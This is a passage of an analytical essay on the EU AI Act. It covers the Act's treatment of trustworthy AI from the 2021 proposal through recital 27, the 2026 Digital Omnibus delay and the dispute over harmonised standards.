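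The democratic objection concerns transparency, accountability and public participation. Technical standards, which the public does not vote on, would largely determine what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight means in practice. The proposal mentions involving affected people in design only as something a voluntary code might include.

The Commission's best answer is that the rules are proportionate, an argument based on the impact assessment it carried out before the proposal. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave the assessment a negative opinion in December 2020 and approved a revised version only in March 2021. According to the Commission's summary, complying with the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's value. Organisations using such a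 system would spend an estimated €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Commission considered mandatory requirements for all AI but chose rules for the systems most likely to do harm, partly so that higher prices would not slow uptake.

The Commission also had a practical reason for self-assessment. In 2021 few people knew how to audit an AI system, so requiring independent checks for every listed use might have created a long queue. The proposal would let the Commission extend these checks to the other areas later, as auditors gained experience.

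These are good reasons to limit how many systems the law covers and to phase in outside checks, but they are much weaker answers to the complaint about individual rights. Letting a rejected applicant take a case to the supervisory authority would add little to the cost of building the software. The Commission replies that better records would make it easier for people to obtain redress under existing law, but this is true only for people who know or suspect that an AI system was involved. The two sides are also partly arguing about different things, because Smuha and colleagues want interferences with rights to be proportionate, while the Commission mostly argues for proportionate burdens on business.

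### Acceptable risk and trust

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (2023), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the EU conflates the trustworthiness of AI with the acceptability of its risks. The structure of the proposal supports this reading. It bans uses of AI that pose unacceptable risks, and Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged acceptable". For most stand-alone systems, the provider would initially make that judgment, though the article does not specify who should.

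Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt reviewed earlier research on trust in institutions and on AI in the public sector, and concluded that the EU had a simplistic concept of trust and was overselling what its law could do. They considered it uncertain whether such a law could produce trust among citizens, and warned that people's trust might not match how trustworthy the systems are. For example, a benefits office might use a system that meets every requirement, while claimants distrust it because the office has treated them badly before. The opposite case is more dangerous, because people might see a CE mark and rely on a system whose provider assessed it carelessly.

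A defender of the proposal could reply that a law needs a threshold someone can apply. An inspector can examine how a provider identified and reduced risks, but would struggle to enforce a duty to "be trustworthy". The articles also contain no promise of trust. If the high-risk requirements prevent some discrimination and accidents, they are worth having even if public opinion does not change.

This defends the articles well, but not what the Commission said about them. In the memorandum, the Commission states flatly that the chosen option "will increase people's trust in AI" and so raise demand. On the web page that announced the plan, *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), the European Commission promised that the regulation "will make sure that Europeans can trust the AI they are using". The charge of overselling therefore seems fair.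 The charge of conflation is also largely right, because the Commission gave the name "trustworthy AI" to a set of requirements that omits redress and makes environmental and social concerns voluntary.

Strict enforcement could even reduce trust for a while, because people would hear about the systems that failed. If those systems really were bad, the loss of trust would be justified.

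## What the AI Act of 2024 says, and what has happened to it since

Parliament and the Council took about three years to turn the Commission's proposal into law. The Council settled its position first, on 6 December 2022. It changed many of the high-risk rules but left the Commission's statement of purpose largely unchanged and added no list of ethical principles. Parliament wanted to change the statement of purpose and add such a list.

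### Parliament's six principles for all AI

In its amendments of 14 June 2023, the European Parliament moved the internal market from first to last among the purposes in recital 1 and put the uptake of "human centric and trustworthy" AI first. It added democracy, the rule of law and the environment to the things the law should protect. Parliament also proposed a purpose clause in Article 1, whereas the Commission had stated the purpose only in the recitals.

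Parliament's more ambitious draft Article 4a would have required everyone who develops, sells or professionally uses AI to make their "best efforts" to follow six general principles. These were the seven requirements of 2019 except accountability, perhaps left out because Parliament's draft covered it elsewhere, through a right to complain to an authority and a right to an explanation.

The article would have applied to every AI system the law covered, including the film-ranking software that the proposal had left to voluntary codes. A provider of a high-risk system would have satisfied the principles by meeting the high-risk requirements. For other systems, companies could have followed the principles through transparency rules, technical standards or codes of conduct, "without creating new obligations". An inspector would therefore have had trouble penalising anyone for making too little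 effort to follow them.

The draft's most practical provision would have required the Commission to include the principles in its requests to the European standards bodies. Those bodies would have had to treat the principles as objectives when writing standards for high-risk AI. The 2021 proposal had left societal and environmental well-being out of the technical rules, and this provision could have brought it in.

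Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. They kept Parliament's purpose clause but moved the principles from the articles to a recital, numbered 14a in the February 2024 text and 27 in the final one. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August.

| Text | Statement of purpose | General principles |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Internal market; no mention of trustworthy AI | None |
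| Council position, December 2022 | Essentially the same | None |
| Parliament's amendments, June 2023 | Uptake of trustworthy AI first, internal market last | Six, in draft Article 4a |
| AI Act, June 2024 | Internal market first, then uptake of trustworthy AI | Seven, in recital 27 |

The internal market comes first for a good legal reason. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, checks that laws based on the EU's power over the internal market actually serve that market. In Germany v Parliament and Council (2000), it struck down a tobacco advertising directive that failed this test. The AI Act would have been easier to challenge if its stated purpose had been mainly ethical.

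### How recital 27 rewrites the guidelines

Recital 27 describes the risk-based approach as the basis for the Act's binding rules, then refers to the 2019 guidelines and their "seven non-binding ethical principles". The word "non-binding" is accurate, and makes it very hard to argue that the Act gave the guidelines legal force by mentioning them.

The guidelines contribute to trustworthy AI "without prejudice to" the Act's binding requirements and other EU law, which means they do not change those rules. A company cannot excuse a breach of the Act by pointing to its good ethics, the abuse that commenters on the 2018 draft had feared. A person harmed by a system that meets every requirement also cannot use the guidelines to add a further requirement.

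The recital calls the AI HLEG's seven requirements "principles" and does not list the four principles behind them. The new name makes sense because "requirements" in the Act means the binding rules for high-risk systems, and using the word for both could have caused confusion. But it also undoes some of the group's work by presenting the seven requirements as abstract values.

The recital also explains each principle except accountability, which it only names. The explanations closely follow Parliament's draft Article 4a, which had none for accountability, and apparently nobody wrote one when accountability was restored as the seventh principle. As a result, the recital does not mention redress, which the AI HLEG had placed under accountability. Its explanation of fairness is also narrower than the AI HLEG's, because it refers to unfair biases that the law already prohibits.

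Two other recitals refer to the guidelines. Under recital 7, the common rules for high-risk systems "should also take into account" the guidelines. Recital 165 encourages providers and users of any AI system to voluntarily apply additional requirements, such as elements of the guidelines.

Article 95 puts this encouragement into the operative part of the law. Under Article 95(2), the AI Office, which is the Commission's department for AI, and the member states must help to draw up codes of conduct, but companies do not have to adopt them. The codes can cover elements of the EU's ethical guidelines for trustworthy AI, environmental sustainability, AI literacy, inclusive design and the protection of vulnerable people. They should have clear objectives and indicators to measure progress.

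Some of what the guidelines asked for became binding, in narrower provisions. Article 85 lets anyone who believes someone has broken the Act complain to the national authority that supervises the market. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects them. This would probably help a rejected job applicant more than a general promise of best efforts. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private ones to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. The Commission's proposal had none of these three provisions.

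### What a purpose clause and a recital can do in court

Under Article 1(1), the Act's purpose is to improve the internal market and promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. Article 3 defines 68 terms, but not "trustworthy" or "human-centric".

Recital 6 partly explains "human-centric": AI should "serve as a tool for people" and aim to increase human well-being. Parliament's version had been stronger, adding that AI should not replace human autonomy and should primarily serve society and the common good.

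The Court of Justice interprets a provision by its wording, its context and the objectives of the law it belongs to, as it explained in Merck (1983). A purpose clause can therefore decide a close case. Suppose a company argues that a recruiter has adequate oversight of a ranking system because the screen has an "override" button, although the recruiter has four seconds for each application. A court could reject this reading as incompatible with the Act's aim of a high level of protection for fundamental rights.

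But Article 1(1) imposes no duty on anyone. No one can sue or fine a company simply for selling untrustworthy AI. The clause also contains several aims that can conflict, so in the same case the company's lawyers would quote the words about innovation and uptake.

Recitals are weaker still. In Casa Fleischhandel (1989), the Court held that a recital may help interpret a rule but cannot itself be a rule. It added in Nilsson (1998) that nobody can rely on a preamble to depart from the law's provisions, and in Deutsches Milch-Kontor (2005) that nobody can rely on one to interpret them in a way clearly contrary to their wording.

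In the final text of the Act, Article 10 itself requires training data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", so companies no longer depend on a recital for a realistic standard.

Recital 27 could matter in court mainly as an aid to interpreting the Act. A judge who needs to decide what "trustworthy" means in Article 1(1), or how much an explanation under Article 86 should contain, may well consult it, because the Act offers little other guidance. The seven principles would then have some influence on how existing duties are interpreted, but the recital could not create an environmental duty for a chatbot or a right to compensation.

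### Can rules like these make AI trustworthy?

A deeper objection to the Act draws on Niklas Luhmann's sociology of risk, which distinguishes a risk, which people take through their own decisions, from a danger, which other people's decisions impose on them. Someone who trusts takes a risk, because they could have chosen differently. But most of the Act's high-risk uses involve people who have little choice. An employee whose company evaluates staff with AI faces the same evaluation whether or not they trust the system, and may never notice any harm it does them.

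Another part of the objection is that the Act's reasoning is circular. People should trust AI because it respects their fundamental rights, but they need a reason to trust it because it may violate those rights. Under Article 82, an authority can find that a system complies with the Act and still presents a risk, which concedes that the requirements may not be enough. Deciding which systems count as high-risk is a political judgement about values, although the Act presents it as a classification of risks. Standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights make much of the remaining judgement. On this view, the Act will have practical effects but is unlikely to create the conditions for trustworthy AI.

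The charge of circularity is the weakest part of the criticism, because any safety law has this form. People worry that a medicine may poison them, and the reason to trust it is evidence that it doesn't. The argument would be circular only if the Act took respect for rights for granted, but it requires tests, records and checks. Article 82 also counts in the Act's favour, because a regulator that can act against a compliant but harmful product deserves more trust than one that cannot. Deciding which harms matter most is political, but someone has to do it, and an elected legislature is a reasonable choice.

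The point about choice is much harder to answer. Employers and banks choose their software, so the Act's requirements can help them decide whom to trust. The people they assess with it need the power to find out what happened and contest it. Articles 85 and 86 give them part of that power. These articles probably matter more to them than anything the Act says about trustworthiness, but the right to an explanation in Article 86 depends on high-risk rules that will not apply for some time.

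### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Act's rules were due to take effect in stages. The bans came first, in February 2025, followed by duties for general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots, in August 2025. Most of the high-risk rules were to follow on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a wider plan to simplify EU digital law. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council approved the text on 29 June, and both institutions signed it on 8 July, less than four weeks before the high-risk rules were due to take effect.

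The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) repeats in its first recital that the AI Act aims to promote human-centric and trustworthy AI. The recital's summary of the Act's aims leaves out democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection, but this has no legal effect because the Omnibus does not change Article 1(1) of the Act. The Omnibus makes larger changes in the articles.

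The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on when standards became available, with these dates as the latest possible, but Parliament and the Council fixed the dates.

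The Omnibus also softens the duty on AI literacy in Article 4, one of the few duties that apply to AI of every risk level. From February 2025, companies and public bodies had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to "support the development" of it, and are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level for any individual. According to the European Parliament and Council, the old duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies. Under the new wording, a company that gives its staff a short course has probably done enough, even if they learn little from it.

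The Omnibus inserts a new Article 4a, unrelated to the Article 4a in Parliament's 2023 draft. Providers of high-risk systems could already use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The new article extends this permission, with the same safeguards, to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI. It could help developers make fairer systems, but it does not require these new groups to look for bias.

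The Omnibus simplifies the AI Act and loosens parts of it, but it also adds two prohibitions. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and those that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to produce such material, or if such output is foreseeable and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The legislators added these red lines to binding law seven years after the AI HLEG dropped its own.

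Other parts of the Act went ahead on time. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act and its new transparency rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). People must now be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious. Companies whose systems generate images, text or sound must mark the output as artificial, and those with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. According to the summary in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, the Act will take full effect in 2028.

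### The missing standards

The main official reason for the delay is that the harmonised standards, which companies were relying on for technical detail, were not ready. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021. The Commission formally asked them for standards in 2023 and revised the request in 2025.

On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that the Official Journal had cited the first harmonised standard under the AI Act, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management for providers of high-risk AI. It deals with how a provider organises its work, such as who is responsible for testing, but does not set how accurate a recruitment system has to be.

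The committee has also been working on a standard called the "AI trustworthiness framework" (prEN 18229 in draft). One part covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and another covers accuracy and robustness. It was not yet a harmonised standard when EN 18286 became the first one. The framework covers much less than the AI HLEG meant by "trustworthiness", and it again omits social and environmental well-being.

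These standards will have more legal force than recital 27. In James Elliott Construction (2016), the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, although private organisations write it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about the work on the AI standards. It said that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public could not see who the experts represented. It wanted rules like those for the Commission's expert groups.

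The comparison with 2019 is awkward for the Commission. The AI HLEG was writing only voluntary guidelines, but its members' names and employers were public, so journalists could count the industry representatives. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the affiliations of the experts writing the standards, Commission officials answered that they had no documents showing them.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the process closely and check each standard before the Official Journal cites it. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. But observers cannot vote, and the Commission argued that it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the law. With AI, technical and legal questions are hard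 to separate. Deciding how much error to accept in a system that screens benefit claims, for example, is a technical choice that also affects people's rights.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their work. It also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency.

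### Does the delay help or hurt?

The case for delay is mostly practical. Without standards, each company would have had to guess what the law required, and national authorities might have judged the same product differently. Many countries had also been slow to set up those authorities. Companies would have spent money on paperwork that they might have had to redo a year later. Delaying the rules until companies can follow them may do more to make AI trustworthy than applying them on schedule.

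Banks welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*), though they still had to tell customers about chatbots from August. Civil society groups opposed it, and more than a hundred of them had already condemned the Commission's wider simplification plans in November 2025 as a rollback of digital rights.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus from the opposite position. She thinks the Act regulates too much and asks too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, Brussels has only gained time. This somewhat understates the new bans and the softer literacy duty, but it is right about the core of the Act. The high-risk requirements are largely unchanged, so companies that found them excessive in 2025 will probably still think so in 2027.

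The extra time is useful only if the standards are ready before the new dates, which will apply whether or not the standards exist. The Omnibus calls on the Commission to have the supporting measures ready "in due time", but only in a non-binding recital. Companies that prepared early for 2026 have already seen that they could have waited, and another postponement is possible, since one standard had been cited by October 2026, with about a year left before the rules apply to the uses in Annex III.

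Employers and banks can go on using AI to rank job applicants and score borrowers. Because of the delay, those applicants and borrowers will have to rely mainly on older laws on discrimination and data protection until December 2027.

The effect will last beyond 2027 for some systems. A company that sells the first copy of a high-risk system before the rules apply can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. The Omnibus confirms that one copy is enough. A provider of recruitment software could release a product in November 2027 and still be selling it to private employers years later. This gives companies a reason to rush out products before the deadline and then avoid improving them, which is hard to reconcile with promoting trustworthy AI. The shortage of standards justifies a later start but does not explain why systems sold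 in the meantime should stay exempt once the standards exist.
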